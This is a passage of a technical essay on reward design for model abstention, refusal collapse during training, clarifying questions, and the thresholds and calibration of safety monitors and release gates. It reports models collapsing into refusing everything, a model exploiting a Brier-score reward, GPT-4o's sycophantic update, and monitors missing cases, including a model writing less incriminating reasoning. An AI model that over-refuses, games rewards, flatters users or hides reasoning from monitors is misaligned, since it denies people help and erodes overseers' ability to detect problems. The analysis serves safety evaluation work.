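Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, subtracting the group mean gives advantages of −0.25 for the wrong answers and 0.75 for the refusals. With a penalty of 9, they are −2.25 and 6.75. After the division, both cases give −0.58 and 1.73. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards. Groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and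 refusals keep some information about the penalty, but they were rare in training and became rarer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive the threshold the model learns instead. Once the model rarely answers, a group of G replies usually contains at most one answer. A correct answer then gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and a wrong one gets −√(G − 1), whatever the penalty λ. The update therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set λ to 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%.

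He et al. left out the division and trained one model to follow the confidence target given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model's behavior barely changed with the target.

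Their method also needed a change of scale. A 90% target means a penalty of 9, and such large penalties made training unstable. Multiplying all three rewards by 0.1 gives 0.1, −0.9 and 0, which keeps the threshold the same and makes the updates much smaller. (Adding 0.9 to each gives 1, 0 and 0.9, which train the model in the same way.) But when training started with the small rewards, the model barely learned to tell the targets apart, so they started with the large penalties and gradually shrank them.

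A model can also learn to refuse everything. In experiments by Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B began each reply by choosing whether to answer or refuse. The training questions were hard enough that answering all of them lost points on average. Within ten updates, the typical probability of answering on a set of easy questions fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When the researchers made the model answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

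The hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The same weights decide whether to answer both kinds, so making answers to hard questions less likely also made answers to easy ones less likely. Recovery is slow because the gradient on this choice is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. At 1%, it is about 25 times weaker than at 50%. The gradient from the KL penalty shrinks by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

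A model that refuses most puzzles early in training does not always collapse into refusing all of them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with λ = 10 that refused 97% of the easier puzzles early on but only about 10% later. With λ = 20, the model ended up refusing everything. *KARL* (2026) says the risk of collapse arises early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the model learns to refuse before it has found any correct answers.

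*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) compares a reply that always earns b with an attempt that earns r with probability p. Its simple prediction is that the model keeps attempting if pr is greater than b. In seven settings, including one that rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" to school mathematics problems, no run with pr greater than b collapsed to the guaranteed reply. A model that is improving may escape this collapse if it has enough time.

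In a logic task with pr just below b, at 95% of it, the outcome depended on whether getting better at the task raised the reward. All four runs recovered when a checker rewarded valid attempts, but all four collapsed when the reward was random with the same initial average. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing that reward once the model has improved. For refusals, that means starting with a low reward for "I don't know" and raising it later.

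*TIAR* (2026) gives a larger reward for refusing when a question is hard. It criticises rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer because they fix the threshold at 50%. Its own reward for refusing is 1 if every attempt at a question fails and 0 if half succeed. Answering is also worth 0 on average when half the attempts succeed, so the break-even point is still 50%. The new reward changes how strongly training pushes the model towards answering or refusing on either side of that point.

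### Setting the reward for declining from the model's own scores

What refusing is worth depends on what happens next. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiSRouter*, arranged five Qwen2.5 models from smallest to largest and let each one answer a question or pass it up the chain. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and passing the question on earned

(1 − α)^0.5

where α says how much the user cares about cost. With w = 0 and c = 1, the threshold is simply the reward for declining, which is 89% for α = 0.2, 71% for α = 0.5 and 45% for α = 0.8. At the middle setting, the chain answered 77% of questions correctly at an average cost of 0.32. The largest model alone managed 85% at a cost of 0.90.

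Zheng and colleagues also made models answer the questions they had declined. At the setting that gives the most weight to cost, a version of Phi-4-mini trained the same way got 55% of them right. The threshold there was 45%, so at least some of those refusals were mistakes. At the most cautious setting, it got 58% right, but the threshold was 89%, so those refusals were justified on average.

For summaries, which aren't simply right or wrong, the researchers set the reward for declining at a percentile of the model's own scores. With α = 0.2, this is the 80th percentile, so the model should answer only when its expected score is in the top fifth. The models learned to decline texts on which they would have scored lower.

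This percentile is computed over the whole training set, whereas the earlier percentile thresholds compare responses to one prompt. It therefore keeps real differences between prompts, along with any per-prompt offsets. Like those thresholds, it can't show whether a summary is good enough. A model that predicted its scores perfectly would decline to summarize four fifths of the texts even if all its summaries were excellent.

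The next model's value would be a better basis for the passing reward than the fixed formula. In the chain, the 7-billion-parameter model has a cost of 0.7 and the largest has a cost of 0.9, so with α = 0.5, passing a question up lowers the reward by 0.1. If the larger model would get 70% of the passed questions right, passing is worth 0.6 to the smaller one, but the fixed formula gives 0.71. The smaller model would then pass questions to the larger model even when it has a 65% chance of getting them right, although it should answer them. Davidov and colleagues describe their reward for quitting both as the fallback's value and as a way to control how often the model quits. It can't reliably be both, because a team that adjusts it to get a convenient refusal rate is no longer measuring the fallback's value.

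### When a question is worth asking

Sometimes the model could answer well if it knew what the user meant. Asking then has a value of its own:

value of asking = average value of the best action after the reply − value of the best action now

The model should ask for clarification if the expected gain from asking exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Acting on the right one earns a reward of 1, and acting on the wrong one earns −1. Acting now on the more likely reading has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model gets it right 95% of the time after asking, the expected reward before the penalty is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Asking is therefore better if the penalty is less than 0.7.

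| Case | Best value without asking | Value after asking | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings at 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Readings at 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 60% and 40%, but fixing a mistake leaves a value of 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.175 |
| 60% and 40%, but one reply suits both readings | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a constant to the reward for every outcome doesn't change whether a model should ask for clarification, just as it doesn't change when to stop sampling. But the burden of interrupting the user has to be measured in the same units as the reward so that the two can be compared.

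Three of the four cases have the same uncertainty about what the user meant, but the value of asking ranges from 0 to 0.7. A rule that asks whenever uncertainty passes some level would treat those three the same. It would also miss requests where the unlikely reading is dangerous. If a model is 95% sure that "clean up this folder" includes deleting the only copy of someone's thesis, and the reward is 1 for being right and −20 for deleting it wrongly, acting at once has an expected reward of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. Asking a question that raises the chance of being right to 99% brings the expected reward to 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79.

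In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate the value of a question before asking it. On a household planning task, this method satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, asking wasn't always efficient by the method's estimates, as in the third row above.

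Another way is to measure a question's value during training. *CLEAT* (2026) runs an interaction once with a particular question and once without it, and uses the difference in final reward as the label for that question. The run without it may still contain other questions the agent chooses to ask, so the label measures what this question adds to the agent's normal behaviour. That behaviour changes as the agent learns, so the labels have to be measured again.

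Asking helps only if the user has the missing information. On prompt B the model lacks a fact about an obscure subject, and the user is unlikely to know it either. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to make this distinction. If a question is answerable, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. If the question lacks necessary information, answering earns 0 and declining earns 0.3, plus 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing.

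The model can't always tell whether a question is answerable, so the rewards imply another threshold. Suppose it would have a 50% chance of being right if the question were answerable. Declining without saying what is missing then has a higher expected reward than answering only if the question has more than an 83% chance of being unanswerable. If the model is sure it can say what is missing, the threshold drops to 60%. But on a plainly answerable question, these rewards favor a wild guess over "I don't know", so they suit a system whose main problem is incomplete questions.

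### Refusals on grounds of harm

This arithmetic doesn't apply neatly to requests for help with something dangerous, where a correct answer does more harm than a wrong one. A model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if it doesn't know how, and should refuse more firmly if it does. A threshold on the chance of being right would instead allow an answer when the model is likely to be right.

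A developer could add a large penalty for harmful answers and keep a single score. But a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the penalty, so the outcome depends on how the developer scaled two unrelated quantities. For the worst cases, it is simpler to remove certain answers with a fixed rule before comparing scores. Adding 100 to every score then does not bring back a removed answer. The model can still choose between the permitted replies, such as a refusal or a safe partial answer, by comparing their scores.

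The rule needs a way to recognise which requests it covers, often a classifier with a cutoff. This cutoff has the same problems as any other, and setting it requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Clarifying questions are also less useful here, because someone with bad intentions can lie about them.

Developers should count the two kinds of refusal separately. If a model declines 30% of medical questions, it matters whether it doesn't know the answers or has learned to treat medicine as forbidden. Raising the reward for "I don't know" is a sensible response to too many wrong answers, but it would make the model treat medicine as even more off-limits if training doesn't distinguish that reply from a refusal to discuss the topic.

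### When a cutoff outside the model needs calibration

A team can also have the model answer every question and report its confidence, then discard answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this to fix collapse, since the model never stops answering during training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions the system answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The team can change the threshold later without retraining the model.

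A standard reward for reporting confidence is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time and says so averages 0.79. A model that never gives a correct answer and reports 0% confidence gets 1, so the score creates an incentive to avoid answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B avoided answering 3% of mathematics problems before training on the Brier score and 99% after. The model was probably exploiting this incentive. Che and colleagues prove that adding more than 1 point to the reward for a correct answer removes it.

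Experiments don't clearly favour either trained refusals or refusals based on a threshold for stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their trained refusals scored higher whenever mistakes were penalised. In experiments by He and colleagues, stated confidence did slightly better with a 4-billion-parameter model and slightly worse with a 30-billion-parameter one.

The outside cutoff depends on accurate confidence estimates. Suppose a wrong answer scores −3, so the threshold is 75%. If the model's confidence is 80% on a group of questions but it is right only 60% of the time, the system answers all of them and averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 per question, when refusing would have scored 0. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern-recognition systems, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds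 for different classes. For language models, the equivalent is the separate calibration for each subject described earlier.

Training a model to refuse removes the need for an explicit cutoff, but the model can misjudge unfamiliar subjects just as badly. He and colleagues' larger model met its confidence targets almost perfectly on school and competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. The reward ratio was correct, but the model overestimated how likely its answers were to be correct.

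For a chatbot that says "I don't know" when it doesn't answer, a sensible reward ratio may be enough. Some mistakes near the threshold do little damage, because answering and refusing are worth nearly the same there. But a team that has promised at most 5% wrong answers about drug doses has to label a sample of the dose answers the system gives, whether the model or a cutoff decides when to refuse.

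## What a monitoring alarm must know about scores

A widely used language model produces far more output than people can read, so automatic monitors score the outputs. An alarm sends the worrying ones to a person or blocks them before the user sees them. Some monitors are harm classifiers, which give dangerous outputs high scores. Others reuse a quality score or a reward model, so a low score signals a problem.

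A monitoring alarm compares outputs from different prompts, so an offset added to every score for one prompt doesn't cancel. It does cancel when a model chooses between answering and refusing, because both replies are to the same prompt. The alarm's other requirements depend on the rule that triggers it.

| Alarm rule | What it needs | Effect of adding 1 to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest 0.1% of outputs | The right order across prompts | None |
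| Alert when an output's risk of harm exceeds 1% | Calibrated probabilities | Every estimated risk changes |
| Alert when the average score changes | A stable mix of prompts | None, if the earlier average includes the shift |

### Choosing which outputs to review

Suppose a team can review four of the eight answers in the worked example and starts with the lowest raw scores. It reads all four answers to prompt A, two of which are good, and none of the four wrong answers to B, so it finds two of the six bad answers. If it uses scores measured from the floor, the lowest four are B4, B3, A4 and B2, all of them bad. The order within each prompt hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from ranking answers to A correctly against answers to B.

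A harm classifier should have smaller offsets than a reward model trained on comparisons, because its training examples share one set of labels across many prompts. Its scores can still be too high on some subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons. False alarms rose only slightly on ordinary traffic but more noticeably on chemistry questions. A queue sorted by such a score would probably contain many harmless questions from chemists.

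A rough signal can still help reviewers decide which conversations to read first. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, about 2% of these do. Reading these first would about double the number of violations reviewers find per hour, but an alarm on each one would be wrong about 98% of the time.

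### When the average score rises as answers get worse

A team might instead watch the average reward-model score and investigate if it falls. Suppose traffic is half prompts like A and half prompts like B, and the share of B later rises to four fifths while the model stays the same.

| | Half the traffic is B | Four fifths is B |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| Average score measured from the floor | −0.55 | −0.88 |
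| Acceptable answers, all traffic | 25% | 10% |
| Acceptable answers to A | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers to B | 0% | 0% |

The raw average rises by 0.72 while the share of acceptable answers falls by more than half. B has a high offset, so each extra B prompt pulls the average up. If the traffic later moved back, the average would fall and the alarm might go off just as users began getting better answers.

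Measuring from the floor makes the average move in the right direction, but it still doesn't show whether the model or the traffic has changed. To find out, the team can record an average for each kind of prompt and combine these averages with fixed weights. With equal weights, the result is 1.2 in both periods, which correctly shows that the model is the same but not that users now get fewer acceptable answers. To track both, the team needs the fixed-weight average and a separate estimate of acceptability in current traffic.

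Changes in traffic affect harm classifiers too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from a second public collection. An operator who saw alarms triple might suspect an attack when only the users had changed. Harder questions could also raise the number of alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of easy chemistry questions and 11% of hard ones. If hard questions grew from 10% to 30% of harmless chemistry traffic, its false-alarm rate would double from 2% to 4%.

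Comparing two models is easier, because the developer can give both the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model generated a new final reply for recent conversations with an earlier model, and the new replies were labelled automatically. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of them would comply with its harassment policy, but warns that traffic drifts after such a test. Labelling errors also matter, because the estimated violation rate is only 0.0466%. If the automatic labeller wrongly marked 0.02% of harmless replies as violations, over two fifths of the reported violations would be mistakes.

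Even on a fixed set of prompts, two models' flag counts aren't directly comparable if the monitor detects one model's bad behaviour more easily than the other's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found Astra less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relies partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from missed cases. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so a real improvement is likely, but the halving could overstate it.

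### Why most alarms can be false

A good classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are harmful. Let d be the share of harmful outputs that the alarm catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is

b · d / ( b · d + (1 − b) · f )

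The next table shows what happens in 10 million outputs if d is 95% and f is 0.1%. Its second row uses OpenAI's harassment estimate as the base rate.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in about 2,100 | 4,427 | 9,995 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001% for half the alarms to be real.

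Precision figures from benchmarks don't carry over to real traffic, because benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught, for this reason. It reports the share of harmful cases caught while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. This measure doesn't depend on how common harm is, but 10% is a loose limit for a busy service. If 1 in 100,000 cases were harmful, an alarm that caught 95% of them at that limit would be right in only about 1 of every 10,000 flags.

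The base rate also determines how to read the score itself. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and its raw score is the log-odds of harm in that balanced mix. If real traffic contains one harmful output in 100,000, the correct log-odds are

score + log( b / (1 − b) ) = score − 11.5

An output that the classifier rates 99% likely to be harmful then has a true risk of about 0.1%. Rebalancing the training data causes the same kind of constant shift in a reward model. The shift doesn't change which outputs are in the riskiest 0.1%, but it makes an alarm set at "50% risk" go off far too often. Subtracting 11.5 from the classifier's log-odds corrects the problem only if the harmful examples in training resemble the harmful outputs in traffic, and the harmless examples resemble the harmless outputs.

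### How costs and review budgets set the threshold

An alarm that is right less than 1% of the time may still be worth having. The break-even point works as it does for refusals. If missing a harmful output costs m and a false alarm costs r, an output is worth flagging when its probability p of being harmful satisfies

p > r / (r + m)

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses a cost of $50 for a missed error and $0.42 for a false alarm in a system that drafts replies to customers, which makes the threshold 0.83%. At these costs, the alarm in the table's first row would just pay for itself, because its 95 catches save $4,750 and its 10,000 false alarms cost about $4,200. At $0.50 per false alarm, it would lose money.

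This threshold is a probability, so the raw score that corresponds to it changes with the base rate. The paper's recommended alarm also changed with the base rate. When 2% of replies contained errors, a single detector with a high cutoff had the lowest expected loss. When 20% did, raising an alarm whenever either of two detectors fired had a lower expected loss.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. Blocking a chemist's question does more harm than sending it to a second classifier, so a team can set a lower threshold for sending it than for blocking it. For help with a chemical weapon, m is so large that even a tiny probability may justify a check.

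Teams often start instead from the number of outputs they can review, and raise the threshold until there are no more alarms than that. This keeps the workload steady but can hide a rise in harm. Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, its reviewers read the riskiest 1,000, and the classifier ranks every harmful output above every harmless one.

| Harmful outputs that day | Alarms | Confirmed by reviewers | Harmful outputs nobody reads |
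|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The number of alarms is the same every day. The share of alarms that are confirmed rises with the first increase, but then the queue is full, so the second increase changes neither figure. Improving the classifier's ranking wouldn't help, because the ranking is already perfect here.

Counting the outputs above a fixed score would reveal the second increase, even if nobody has time to read them all. The count can also rise because harmless traffic has changed, so reviewers should read a few outputs from each range of scores to find out why it rose. A random sample would avoid relying on the scores, but it is impractical for rare harms. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000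 outputs without finding any harm to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

### Figures from deployed classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past it but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

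With those thresholds, the system blocked over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be 0.25 or 0.5 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. People searched each system for *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five dangerous questions.

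| System | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The first two systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Both refused a smaller share of production traffic, which is further evidence that a threshold's alarm rate depends on the traffic.

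The last system begins with a linear probe, a classifier that runs on the language model's internal activations and takes very little compute. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of the total. More than 99% of the probe's alarms therefore led to no refusal, which is acceptable because those alarms only triggered another automatic check. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. If a new version of the probe scored everything 1 point higher, the final score would rise by 0.55, and the cutoff would have to rise by the same amount.

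The probe system needs about one-fortieth of the compute that the single classifier does, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attack queries would turn up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. These counts aren't detection rates for individual outputs. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, about 1.4% succeeded against a probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

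OpenAI uses a similar design for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations on the subject, and a reasoning model then checks them for dangerous content. OpenAI reports in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that the first stage caught 96.0% of biology conversations with a precision of 73.7%. The second stage caught 83.8% of dangerous content with a precision of 64.7%, on a test set of difficult cases. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more.

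Converting the second stage's precision into a false-alarm rate requires knowing what share of the test cases were dangerous. If half were, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones; if a tenth were, about 5%. Neither figure would apply to ordinary biology questions, which are easier to recognise as harmless.

Any monitor catches more by flagging more, so a fair comparison sets every monitor to the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless data (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, 2026). These detection rates therefore don't show which of the two companies' systems is better.

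### Whether raw scores are calibrated enough

An alarm based on a stated risk needs scores that work as probabilities, which these systems' thresholds don't require. Studies of *guard models*, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, suggest that raw scores often don't work that way. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) evaluates guard models with the usual measure, expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct.

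In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best-calibrated guard model had an average error of 8.75 percentage points. Two of the most accurate classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores. Even a much smaller average error could make an alarm for rare harms unreliable. If a model estimates a risk at 1% when it is really 5%, the error is only 4 points, but the true risk is five times the estimate. Asking a language model to state its confidence in words is unlikely to help, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes such statements as notoriously badly calibrated.

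A team that only wants to limit false alarms doesn't need its scores to be probabilities, but a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Researchers usually summarise ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the rest score below them all. The AUROC is high, at 0.94, but an alarm that may flag at most 5% of harmless cases catches none of the harmful ones.

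Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar real case. A small AI agent read web pages, emails or other material containing planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would obey them. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao treats this result as insufficiently supported because the plan called for at least 40 harmful cases, but a probe that worked well at that threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance. Thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new data. Results were better in two other tests, with 64% and 72% of cases caught at the 5% setting.

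*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. On 4,200 decisions by AI agents, 12% of which were violations, two AI monitors had a higher AUROC than a simple rule (0.96 against 0.90). But only 72% and 74% of the monitors' alarms flagged actual violations, compared with 98% of the simple rule's.

Gao also points out that false alarms build up over an agent's steps, just as false acceptances build up over repeated samples. The team should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each whole task.

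A team can limit false alarms using only harmless examples, which are plentiful. By Gao's formula, it needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Measuring detection takes harmful examples, and if those occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team will rarely see a real one. Developers therefore rely on attacks they invented or paid for, and an alarm that detects 95% of those could detect a very different share of actual misuse.

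## Whether a model should be released

Alarms can detect harm only from a model that people already use. Before releasing a model or giving more people access to it, a developer needs a *deployment gate*, a test that the model must pass first.

A relative gate compares the new model with another model. The developer might require that people prefer the new model's answers to the last model's, that no test result gets worse, or that the new model adds no risk beyond that of models rivals have already released. An absolute gate uses a fixed standard instead. It can set a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000, require extra safeguards above a certain level of hacking skill, or require a written argument that the risk is acceptable.

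If two models answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores their answers, any per-prompt offset shifts both averages equally. The difference between the averages can therefore be meaningful even if neither average is meaningful on its own. A fixed release threshold on these scores requires the same zero point for every prompt, and a limit on failures requires labels that show which answers are unacceptable.

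### Why developers compare a new model with the last one

A developer needs relatively few comparisons to show that people prefer a new model's answers. If people actually prefer them 60% of the time, about 150 comparisons give the developer an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the true figure is above half.

Comparisons also cancel errors that affect both models. Suppose an AI judge catches every unacceptable answer but wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable ones. If the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the judge reports 4.0% and 4.9%. A limit of 3% would block both models, although both meet it. The measured gap of 0.97 points is close to the true gap of 1 point. (The ratio is less reliable, because the new model looks only 24% worse when it actually fails twice as often.)

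If millions of people have used the previous model without serious trouble, a developer who shows that the new model does no worse on the same tests has some reason to expect similar results from its release.

Outside evaluators can find comparative questions easier too. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

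### How a model can win 60% of comparisons and fail more often

Suppose an old and a new model both answer 1,000 prompts, and raters pick the better answer to each.

| Old model's answer | New model's answer | Prompts | New model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 940 | 585 |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 40 | 0 |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 10 | 5 |
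| Total | | 1,000 | 600 |

The new model wins 60% of the comparisons, but it gives 50 unacceptable answers where the old one gave 20. The raters made no mistakes, and they chose the acceptable answer whenever there was only one. The new model wins because far more of its answers are acceptable than unacceptable, and the acceptable ones are usually a little better than the old model's. A model could even win 60% of comparisons and fail on all the other prompts when its predecessor never failed.

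Raters may also prefer some of the unacceptable answers. If flattery leads them to prefer the new model's answers on 30 of the 40 prompts in the third row, the model's win rate rises to 63%, but it still fails 50 times.

### How small regressions add up

A rule against any rise in failures would block this model. Such rules need some tolerance because results vary by chance. If the old model fails 10 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 18, a standard statistical test doesn't show with 95% confidence that the new model is worse.

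The tolerance applies again at every release. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% and the developer lets each release raise it by up to a tenth of its current value. The rate can reach 1.6% after five releases and 2.6% after ten, even though every release passed. If the developer instead compared each model with the first one, the rate could never exceed 1.1%. This comparison works like an absolute gate whose bound comes from the first model's performance.

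Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes several small changes of this kind from Opus 5. The new model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election-integrity results fell slightly, within the margin of error. These results don't show that Opus 5.5 was unsafe to release, but declines that are each within the margin of error could add up over five releases to one well outside it.

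A claim that safeguards are as robust as before only compares two models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company says the safeguards are equally robust. If so, users have fewer requests blocked with no loss of protection. But outsiders can't learn from the comparison how often attacks succeed against either version.

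### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a model that had done well in comparisons, then withdrew it within days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

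The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions,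 a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check before release because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. That training made thumbs-ups less informative, just as a cutoff loses its calibration when training pushes scores up.

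An absolute threshold for release wouldn't necessarily have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. A strict limit on any of these tests would have missed sycophancy too, so OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a limit on how much was acceptable.

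OpenAI then committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. The first change matters most, because a favourable average among users can no longer outweigh a serious objection from testers.

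### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare

To show that a failure is rare, a developer needs many trials. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

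Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Requiring no failures would also block many models that meet the limit. The table shows how often a model would pass if its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the model passes |
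|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
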